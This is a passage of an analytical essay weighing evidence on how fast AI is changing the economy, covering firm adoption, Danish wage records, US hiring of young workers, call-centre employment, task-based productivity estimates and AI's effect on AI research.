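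Baslandze and colleagues think the reported gains exceed the implied ones because revenue takes time to arrive and does not yet reflect better quality. That would fit the J-curve. But the gap would look the same if finance chiefs had overestimated the gains from AI, as METR's developers did. Revenue figures for the next few years could help distinguish these explanations, because delayed gains should eventually appear in them.

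More than 40% of the firms had not invested in AI in 2025. When asked why, 42% called the technology too immature and 36% said their workforce lacked the training to use it, so neither obstacle clearly dominates. The difference matters for the two views because better models could resolve the immaturity fairly quickly, while training takes time inside each firm.

### Managers as gatekeepers

Even if a chief executive wants AI, the managers below decide much of what happens. In an earlier study of football factories in Pakistan, workers misled the owners about a new cutting technology that would have saved money, and few factories adopted it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested whether worries about jobs could make managers hold AI back.

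Researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three two-minute videos. One presented evidence that AI raises productivity, another that it displaces workers, and the control video gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their plans.

The video about displaced workers reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. Managers who watched it also saw fewer benefits in AI and more risks. The productivity video had no significant average effect, perhaps because most managers already liked AI, but it made managers whose teams used little AI more willing to promote it.

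The experiment measured what managers said they would do, minutes after watching a video that may have hinted at the expected answer. About three-quarters of them already had teams that used AI every week, and nobody checked whether any team later used it less. Still, the result suggests that resistance from managers could slow adoption more as AI improves, because more capable AI would bring more news about lost jobs. Proponents of fast transformation could reply that firms with reluctant managers will lose business to firms without them, but that also takes time.

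### What pace would count against either view

A rapid rise in the number of people who use a chatbot is consistent with the slow-diffusion view. If ordinary firms rebuilt their work around AI within two or three years and output per worker rose sharply as a result, that would be strong evidence against it. If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by about 8 percentage points a year, the recent pace in Census Bureau data, it will reach half by about the end of 2029. That would still be consistent with the view, because a firm can count as a user without changing how it works.

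Slow adoption by ordinary firms is hardly a problem for the fast-transformation view, at least before strong AGI. Its proponents expect AI companies to adopt first, and the worker survey gives no reason to doubt this. Computer and information research scientists have the highest adoption rate of any occupation, at 87%, although proponents of the slow-diffusion view would also have expected them to rank near the top. It would be a bigger problem if firms had cheap AI that could do nearly any job and still took decades to use it. That would be evidence against rapid change in the wider economy, but not against AI automating its own research.

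Growth in the share of work hours assisted by AI is more useful for testing the two views than the current level, but it will take years of data to show which view fits better. The table extends the rise since late 2024 in two ways, first at a constant percentage growth rate and then by a constant number of percentage points a year. Neither column is a forecast by proponents of either view.

| | Growing by a third each year | Growing by 1.5 points each year |
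|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 (measured) | 6% | 6% |
| End of 2028 | 13% | 10% |
| Mid-2031 | 26% | 14% |
| Half of all work hours | About 2033 | About 2055 |

The same few data points therefore give a date in the early 2030s or the 2050s, depending on the shape of the curve. At the end of 2028 the two paths would still be only about three percentage points apart, less than the jump the Census Bureau caused by rewording one question. Wide but shallow use in 2026 is about equally likely early in a steep rise and early in a slow one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

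## Earnings, hours and hiring after adoption

Workers who save time with AI might earn more or work fewer hours, or their employers might need fewer workers. Surveys alone are a poor way to measure these effects, because people misjudge how much AI helps them and can only guess what they would have earned without it. Denmark has unusually good data because its government records every employee's pay and hours each month, and its statistics office can survey people and link their answers to those records.

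### Danish workers before and after ChatGPT

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used these links to study 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful. These were software development, teaching, journalism, accounting, office clerical work, law, marketing, HR, financial advice, customer support and IT support. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2023 and did the same in late 2024. About 25,000 gave complete answers each time. The pay records run to December 2024, two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

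Chatbots had spread widely in these occupations by then. About 43% of workers had employers who encouraged chatbot use, and only 6% had employers who banned it. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had still used one for work. Where employers encouraged use, bought a chatbot for the firm and trained staff, 93% had used one and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

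Chatbot users earned more than similar workers in the same occupation who did not use them. The gap was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbots and 4% for other users. But users had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots cannot be the reason. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much each group's earnings had changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

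estimated effect = change in users' earnings − change in non-users' earnings

Suppose users earned 109 in November 2022 and non-users earned 100. If users earn 115.5 two years later and non-users earn 106, both groups have gained 6%. The estimated effect is zero, even though users still earn more.

This method assumes that without chatbots the two groups' earnings would have grown at the same rate. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so the main estimates also subtract each group's own trend. With this correction, the estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages are all close to zero, and the confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2%. Without the correction, the intervals for earnings exclude effects larger than 3%.

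The 2% limit may be slightly too tight. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate the trend over the whole period, including the two years after ChatGPT, so subtracting it can remove part of an effect that builds up gradually. This seems to have happened in their results on occupation changes. By December 2024, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more than non-users, by the equivalent of about 4% of a full-time job. The estimate that subtracts a trend is only 1.3%.

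The near-zero result for earnings also holds among daily users, people who reported saving more than an hour a day, and people whose employers had provided both tools and training. It holds in each of the 11 occupations too, although those estimates are much less precise. Workers' own reports match the records, with 97.7% of users saying chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. Total hours worked changed by about the same amount in both, and the estimates rule out effects above 2%. Many people at the other workplaces also used chatbots, so the comparison is between more and less AI use.

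Changing occupation was the only outcome in the official records that clearly differed for chatbot users. Users who switched tended to move to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped them do jobs they lacked experience for. But the move may also have led to the chatbot use, if people who had just started an unfamiliar job turned to a chatbot for help.

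Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared whole occupations and found a different result for pay. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, they report that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Their comparison could capture gains shared by users and non-users in the same occupation, which the Danish comparison would miss, but it could also capture the effect of anything else that raised pay in those occupations.

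### Why saved time may not raise pay

The simplest explanation is that most people saved little time. In the 2025 version of the Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the average saving at 3% of working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. If employers passed on half of that as higher pay, earnings would rise by 1.5%, too little for the study to detect. The true savings may have been smaller if Danish workers overestimated them, as METR's developers did.

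About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Some of these tasks existed only because of AI. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks of this kind, such as checking AI's output, writing rules for its use or fitting it into existing systems. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

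A new task can be worth a lot or very little. A marketing specialist who drafts twice as many advertisements may bring in more customers, while a teacher who spends an evening checking homework for AI writing is only dealing with a problem AI created. This difference doesn't appear in the records, because both work the same hours for the same pay.

Slow wage setting probably isn't the main reason for the Danish result, although it could delay raises. Most workers in the study negotiate with their employer every year, so they had one or two chances to ask for higher pay. Collective agreements set teachers' pay centrally, whereas software developers and marketers bargain individually and reported larger time savings. Humlum and Vestergaard found no systematic difference in chatbots' estimated effects on these groups' earnings, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a modest one.

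Employers may also have kept the gains. A firm that pays for a chatbot and teaches its staff to use it has little reason to raise wages if the staff would be no more productive elsewhere. This explanation works less well for people who learned to use chatbots on their own, because their pay did not rise either, even though they could take that skill to a rival. If employers did keep the gains, their profits should have grown, but the study's financial data on firms stop in 2022.

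Finally, competition can pass the gains on to customers. If every accounting firm does a tax return in less time, each may have to cut its prices to keep its clients, so wages and profits may not rise. But if only some firms used AI well, they should have taken business from the others and needed more staff, unless AI cut the staff needed for each job by about as much as their business grew. The Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not grow faster than the rest.

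The two views depend on different explanations from this list. The fast-transformation view holds only if the savings were small because the AI was weak, so that they grow as AI improves. The slow-diffusion view also implies that AI will eventually transform the economy, so it holds only if the new tasks include useful reorganisation that pays off later. Humlum and Vestergaard favour this interpretation and suggest that some firms may be in the dip of a J-curve. However, new tasks would also appear if AI simply created extra work, so distinguishing reorganisation from extra work requires evidence of a later payoff. Neither view depends on slow wage setting, which would delay pay rises by only a few years, or on who receives the gains, because output can grow whether they go to workers, employers or customers.

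### Young workers in exposed jobs

Average earnings and hours could stay flat while employers stop hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for this change in hiring in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their data cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do or assist with.

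They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three, which gives

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. The same gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

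Firms mostly cut hiring instead of dismissing people. Young workers' likelihood of leaving their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. Base pay followed similar trends across age and exposure groups, but the data exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter a lot in some exposed jobs.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its Claude models to do a task for them or to help them do it themselves. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly delegated tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly used it for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which beginners have, more easily than knowledge gained from experience. They present their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

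### Objections to the payroll evidence

Interest rates are one rival explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. Rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and more expensive borrowing can make firms hire less. In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that higher rates affect overall employment but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August update adds that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

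The August paper also estimates how much other differences between occupations could explain. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with a different set of firms in each of its two columns.

| Difference taken into account | Gap, firms observed since 2018 | Gap, firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
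| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result, although the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may not suit office work very well. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap by half or more, and it is no longer significant at the 5% level. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared for work, which would have reduced hiring in graduate jobs even without AI. Or AI may be replacing the knowledge that graduates bring, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

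Another objection is that the decline started too early. Employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones at the start of the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and had lost all of that gain by November 2022. It has since fallen by about 17 points more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level, which is a good reply to the claim that the pandemic explains the whole decline. But relative employment fell by about five points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, with no obvious acceleration.

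The decline may also be unusually large at ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, where the interval includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and disagree most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. The 19% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for the whole American economy.

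Exposure is also an imperfect stand-in for AI use. Five other measures of exposure gave similar results, but they all rate occupations, so they cannot show which employers use AI. ADP's records are anonymous, so the researchers could not match firms to data on adoption. The decline was steepest in the states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

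The Danish data do identify which employers promoted AI, and they give some reason to doubt that adoption caused the decline. Young workers' share of employment also fell in several exposed Danish occupations, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces encouraging chatbots could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in that share.

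Both results could be right. Firms that expect AI to do junior work soon may stop hiring before they adopt it, which would reduce hiring at both kinds of Danish workplace. The Danish records also end in 2024, and about a third of the American gap opened after that. The next step is to link payroll records for 2025 and 2026 to each employer's use of AI.

### Call centres

Customer support is a good place to look for job losses, because AI raised agents' output by 15% in the study of a software company's support staff. If every call centre made the same gain and customers asked for the same amount of help, the industry would need about 13% fewer agents (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted larger losses in July 2025. He told a Federal Reserve audience that some kinds of job would be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as the clearest example, according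 to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

Employment has fallen much less than that. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. At the end of each of the last eight quarters, the workforce was smaller than a year earlier, which had not happened in any previous quarter since 2009. The most recent of these falls was the steepest.

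The timing and a comparison with other office work are both consistent with an effect of AI. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office jobs before ChatGPT's release, but has since stalled or declined while other white-collar work has kept growing. A general downturn would not explain that difference, but another change specific to customer service might, such as companies moving customers from phone calls to apps.

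Only 10.8% of call-centre workers in these countries who change jobs go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls, reports growth instead. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of nearly 4% that brought the total to 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan. The figures come from the industry, which has an interest in showing that AI has not hurt it. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports the trade association's claim that AI is helping the sector.

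These figures don't contradict Revelio's. The global decline began in rich countries, and a company that moves support work from Texas to Manila cuts jobs in one place and adds them in the other. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that American firms are still hiring abroad. The Philippine total also includes back-office work, and it covers 2025, while Revelio's series continues into 2026.

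Employment in the Philippines has grown, but it might have grown faster without AI. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes outsourcing revenue that is still rising while employment growth slows, as one would expect if each worker produced more. The wider outsourcing industry has also lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. But The Straits Times column points out that the old target required growth of 9.6% a year, far above the recent rate, so it may just have been too ambitious. American proposals to keep call centres at home could also discourage clients from expanding in the Philippines.

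Call centres are weak evidence for either view, because the early stage of a rapid decline could look much like a slow one. Their employment fell 5.3% in two and a half years, which is far from the disappearance Altman described, but it is now falling faster, and call-centre work is one of the occupations that AI suits best.

### What near-zero average effects rule out

The Danish result limits how much AI can have raised pay, but not how much it raised output. As a rough approximation,

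effect on pay = gain in output × share of the gain that goes to pay

The 2% limit on the rise in pay is compatible with many combinations of output gain and the share of that gain that went to pay. If chatbots raised users' output by 3%, up to two-thirds of the gain could have gone to pay. If they raised output by 15%, the share could have been at most 13%, and if they raised it by 50%, at most 4%. Very large gains are therefore hard to believe unless employers or customers received almost all of the benefit.

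The workplace results make large gains even less likely. If AI had raised output per worker by 50%, employers that embraced it would probably have needed far fewer staff, or grown quickly because they could charge less. It would be a coincidence if these two effects cancelled out almost exactly in total hours, hiring and departures, including among young workers. More likely, the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 made a modest difference to most users.

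That conclusion does not extend to coding agents and other systems that do whole tasks by themselves, because the Danish records end before those tools spread. The American payroll data run to June 2026, so they cover the early spread of agents. They suggest that agents had not caused widespread job losses by then, even in the most exposed occupations, though they cannot rule out effects on particular groups.

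Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The Danish data are from 2024, so they cannot test a forecast for the years up to 2030. They are evidence against the view that chatbots alone would sharply change pay or employment within two years, but neither *AI 2027* nor *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that.

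The near-zero averages therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Slow diffusion would be much harder to reconcile with a later study of the same design that found employers using agents had cut their total hours by a fifth within two years while producing as much as before. Another result near zero would fit the slow-diffusion view slightly better, but it could also be consistent with *AI 2027*, which predicts that the largest changes will start inside AI companies.

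## From time saved on tasks to national productivity

Pay records don't show any gain that employers keep or pass on to customers, but national output should include it. The usual measure is labour productivity, or output divided by hours worked. To estimate how much AI could raise it, economists multiply the share of work that AI affects by the gain on each affected task. Published estimates of this kind differ more than tenfold.

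### Share of work times saving per task

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from the 1970s. Under the theorem, a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total output by the size of the improvement times that part's share of the economy. For example, a 5% improvement in a tenth of the economy adds about 0.5% to total output. The theorem assumes competitive markets, and it becomes less accurate as the improvement gets larger.

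Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used it for a well-known low estimate, which first circulated in 2024. He started from the roughly 20% of tasks that AI could affect and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. To estimate the saving on these tasks, he averaged results from two early studies, Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The result was 27% of labour costs, or about 15% of all costs.

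gain over ten years = 0.046 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

This gain in total factor productivity is less than 0.1% a year. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest because it is based on savings from people using GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT.

### An estimate from chat transcripts

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), both at Anthropic, applied the same theorem to newer data in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* and got a far larger result. They had Anthropic's Claude model read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user actually spent. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

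They then matched the conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. They used Claude to estimate the share of time workers spend on each task, and wage data to weight each occupation by its importance in the economy. They assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for ten years, roughly doubling the growth rate since 2019. This estimate assumes that everyone adopts AI for these tasks within the decade and that AI does not improve.

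METR restated the calculation in a simpler form. Claude handles about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and a time saving of 80% makes people five times as fast, so

gain = 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

METR puts this gain at roughly 17%. That figure is a logarithmic gain, so the exact rise in output is slightly larger, about 19% (5^0.11 ≈ 1.19). Over ten years, this works out to the 1.8% a year that Tamkin and McCrory report.

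Their estimate of the gain in total factor productivity is about 11% over the decade, some 15 times Acemoglu's. They assume AI affects 11% of tasks, which is only 2.4 times his 4.6%. Most of the difference comes from the gain per task, for which they use ln 5, or 1.61, and he uses a labour saving of 0.27. That gain depends on how much time AI saves, which productivity trials are meant to measure. If AI raised output on the same 11% of tasks by only 15%, as in the customer-support study, the gain would be 0.11 × ln 1.15, or about 1.5% over the decade.

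### How the other tasks limit the gain

Multiplying by ln 5 assumes that people still spend 11% of their time on the tasks that AI speeds up, and so complete five times as many of them. That is plausible if the extra work is useful. A marketing team might well use five times as many draft advertisements, but a teacher doesn't need five times as many lesson plans for the same number of lessons.

The opposite assumption is that people need every task in fixed proportions. Take 100 hours of work, of which AI affects 11. Those 11 hours shrink to 2.2, the other 89 stay the same, and the whole job now takes 91.2 hours. In 100 hours, people can therefore do 100/91.2 ≈ 1.10 times as much. In general, if AI makes people β times as fast on a share s of their work,

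output multiple = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ β)

This is the bottleneck formula. As β grows, the second term approaches zero and the multiple approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s). With s at 11%, even infinitely fast AI would raise output by only 12%.

Both cases belong to a more general formula that Cunningham gives, in which ε is the elasticity of substitution between the faster tasks and the rest:

output multiple = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

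An elasticity of 0 gives the bottleneck formula, and as the elasticity approaches 1, the result approaches β^s. The table applies the formula to METR's figures.

| How tasks combine | Output multiple | Extra growth a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (ε = 0) | 1.10x | 0.9 points |
| Same division of time as before (ε = 1) | 1.19x | 1.8 points |
| Tasks replace one another fairly easily (ε = 2) | 1.44x | 3.7 points |

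The results also depend on whether the 11% was measured before or after AI. The table treats it as the share of time that these tasks took before AI. If it were the share they take now, the first and last results would swap places. With fixed proportions, people spend less time on a task once it gets faster, so a task that takes 11% of hours today would have taken a far larger share before AI. An estimate that mixes shares from before and after AI could be too high or too low.

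In its fourth Economic Index report (2026), Anthropic tested how much such assumptions change the 1.8-point estimate. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks in the same occupation, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points a year. With an elasticity of 1.5, it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6. These figures don't exactly match the table because Anthropic used a larger sample, in which the speedup varied from task to task. Nobody has measured the right elasticity for the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of only 0.25 for software, which suggests that bottlenecks can be severe in at least one industry that uses AI heavily.

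### Whether the chats represent the work

METR mainly objects to the 80% figure. The government's list describes groups of tasks, such as preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents", while a conversation with Claude might cover one memo. Claude may have made writing that memo five times as fast, but the calculation applies the same speedup to every document in the group.

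Suppose an office worker spends one hour a week on routine memos, which AI lets them write five times as fast, and three hours on sensitive letters, where AI doesn't help. With AI, the worker may write many more memos and still spend four hours a week on documents. The transcripts would show a fivefold speedup and the time spent on this group of tasks would be unchanged, even though AI sped up only a quarter of the original work. If every group were like this, the affected share would be 2.75% instead of 11%, and the gain would fall from 0.177 to about 0.044, or 0.4% a year.

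METR argues that with enough of this shifting within groups, a very large speedup in the transcripts can come with almost no gain in value. Cunningham and Whitfill think such substitution may partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while national growth remains modest.

The transcripts also leave out the time people spend checking and repairing Claude's work after the conversation ends. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this and note that randomized trials have usually found smaller savings. They tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That is respectable, since Claude saw only a title and a short description. But the test covered only how long tasks take people, not how much time AI saves them.

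Accounting for failures also lowers the estimate. Multiplying each task's gain by Claude's success rate on it, Anthropic got 1.2 points instead of 1.8 for conversations in its chat app, and 1.0 for requests that businesses send through their own software. Assuming an elasticity of 0.5 as well lowered these figures to 0.8 and 0.6. Claude judged its own success, so the correction for failures may be too small.

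The cut-off for counting a task is less visible but changes the estimate even more. The later report used a million conversations and counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. With a cut-off of 15, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year. Anthropic says it chose 200 because that cut-off reproduced the earlier result, so the second 1.8 does not independently confirm the first. Finding a task 15 times in a million conversations is very weak evidence that AI could speed up that task everywhere, but nobody knows what the right cut-off is.

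### What a one-off gain leaves out

All these calculations estimate the effect of doing existing work faster. *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), compares three kinds of invention to show other possible effects. The light bulb made workplaces safer and better lit, so productivity grew faster while firms were installing bulbs. Once everyone had them, productivity stayed higher but grew no faster than before. The electric dynamo led to further inventions, including new factory layouts, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The microscope improved research, which can raise growth for as long as it keeps producing useful results.

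In estimates based on Hulten's theorem, AI is like the light bulb, a one-time improvement to existing tasks. On the slow-diffusion view, it is more like the dynamo, with most of the gain still to come as firms reorganise around it. The fast-transformation view is right only if AI is like the microscope in speeding up research, and if that includes research on AI itself. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but they add that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

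In a related criticism, the post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important one, faster research and development. It argues that even a moderate change, such as more fields making discoveries with large amounts of computing, could double productivity growth. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they leave out research too. Their estimate could therefore be too low, because AI may improve and speed up science, or too high, because it may overstate the time savings.

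### The American economy in late 2026

US productivity growth has been healthy but not extraordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Bureau raised this to 2.4% on 8 December, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the quarter, revised up from 3.4%.

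One fast quarter is not a sign of takeoff, because quarterly rates can look much more dramatic than the gain over a full year. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, which means it rose by about 1.2% in three months. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, a year earlier, was also 4.9%, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that productivity rose only 1.9% over the year to that quarter.

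Revisions to productivity data can be as large as the effects economists are looking for. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Because output was unchanged, average productivity growth over the current business cycle rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. December's revision for the third quarter added 0.3 percentage points to the yearly figure, half of Anthropic's lowest estimate of what AI might add.

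Investment in AI also raises output directly, because a data centre counts as output when a company builds it, even if it then stands idle. Axios reported in November 2026 that the upward revision to growth reflected business investment driven by the AI build-out, as well as consumer spending. Suppose an economy with an output of 100 builds data centres worth 2 more than it did the year before, and half of the increase pays for imported chips. Output rises by 1%, since only the domestic half counts. That rise reflects companies' expectations of AI and doesn't measure whether AI has made offices more productive.

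Investment is less closely linked to productivity because construction also takes hours of work. It raises output per hour during construction if that work produces more per hour than other work does, and it can do so later by giving workers more equipment. Total factor productivity would separate gains due to better methods from those due to extra equipment, but it is harder to measure than output per hour.

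In a 2026 essay, the economist Chad Syverson notes that productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. He doubts that AI alone started this acceleration, because growth picked up before ChatGPT existed, when AI investment was still small. New businesses and job changes had increased at about the right time and may explain part of it. But AI could be contributing now.

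Workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues reported that AI was saving 2.2% of all work hours by mid-2026. If all of that time had gone into extra output since late 2022, it would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, close to the 0.7-point acceleration. But the match is probably a coincidence. The savings are self-reported, some of the freed time went to low-value work, and AI would have to explain almost all of an acceleration that began without it.

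Syverson also checked whether productivity had sped up most in the industries that use AI most. The relationship was positive but weak enough to be due to chance. Retail accounts for much of the weakness, since it uses little AI but its productivity sped up a lot. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping an industry just because it doesn't fit.

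Labour's share of income is also hard to interpret. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This share should fall if AI is replacing workers, but it would also fall if profits rose for any other reason, or if companies had to set aside more income to replace chips that wear out or become obsolete quickly.

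### Growth that fits both views and growth that does not

The two views are clearer about timing and mechanism than about growth rates, so any growth figures attached to them are rough. According to Syverson, past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. If AI follows that pattern, as the slow-diffusion view suggests, American productivity might grow by 2.5% to 3% a year, starting sometime in the next couple of decades. Growth could be slow before then if firms are in the dip of a J-curve.

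The fast-transformation view implies much faster growth, but only after AI has automated AI research and firms have begun to use the results. Some enthusiasts expect AI to add 5 to 10 percentage points a year to growth, but Syverson notes that no economy-wide record has ever shown such a gain. In 2025, both sides forecast that the world in early 2029 would be much like today's. If they are right, a growth explosion before then is unlikely.

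| Period | Slow-diffusion view | Fast-transformation view |
|---|---|---|
| To early 2029 | About 1% to 3% a year | About 1% to 3% a year |
| Mid-2030s | Up to about 3% a year | Possibly 5% a year or much more |

A one-point change in productivity growth in either direction therefore does little to distinguish the two views. If growth rose from 2.2% to 3.2%, slow-diffusion proponents could compare it with the boom of 1995 to 2004, when growth was nearly 3%, and fast-transformation proponents could call it the start of a steep curve. If growth fell to 1.2%, both could point to disruption from reorganising, or to a recession unrelated to AI. Even the full 1.8-point increase estimated by Tamkin and McCrory, though it would make growth faster than in past booms, would not require automated research, because the estimate assumes no further progress in AI.

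Several years of productivity growth above 5% would be evidence against the slow-diffusion view. At 2.2% a year, output per hour doubles in about 32 years, and at 5% in about 14. To add five points a year for ten years, AI would have to raise output to 1.63 times what it would otherwise have been. Under the scaling formulas, with a fivefold speedup, AI would have to affect about 30% of all work if people keep dividing their time as before, and about 48% if they need every task in fixed proportions. Tamkin and McCrory's figure for this share was 11%, and even that assumed universal adoption. Firms would have to rebuild much of their work around AI within a decade, which they would not do under the slow-diffusion view.

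Suppose a reader thinks three consecutive years of growth above 5% before 2036 have a 40% chance on the fast-transformation view and a 2% chance on the slow-diffusion view. These probabilities are only a judgement. If such growth happened, the likelihood ratio would be 20 in favour of fast transformation. If it did not, the ratio would be 60/98, or about 0.6. That update is much smaller because, on the fast-transformation view, AI may transform research well before it transforms the wider economy.

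## AI's effect on AI research itself

If the fast-transformation view is right, national statistics will show the change late, because AI will first speed up the companies that build it. Evidence of this speedup comes from company records, staff interviews and tests of AI agents, mostly from the second half of 2026. Hardly any comes from randomized trials, except small ones such as METR's fixed-task pilot.

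### From faster coding to faster progress

Faster coding does not speed up AI progress by the same factor. Researchers also choose experiments, interpret results and discuss what to try next, and the supply of compute limits both their experiments and the training of new models.

The table follows an eightfold gain in coding through these steps. It combines assumptions from several people, so the figures are only an illustration.

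| Step | Assumption | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | AI raises it eightfold | 8x |
| Researcher's output | Coding took half of working time before AI (8^0.5) | 2.8x |
| Algorithmic progress | Compute for experiments stays the same (2.83^0.55) | 1.8x |
| Overall AI progress | Algorithms normally supply half of it, as in *AI 2027* | 1.4x |

The third row uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

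algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The gain can disappear at any of these steps. If experiments already have to wait for chips, having more ideas mostly makes the wait longer. If AI makes it easy to run experiments that were not worth running, researchers produce more code but research hardly benefits. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so the productivity gain from AI has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace.

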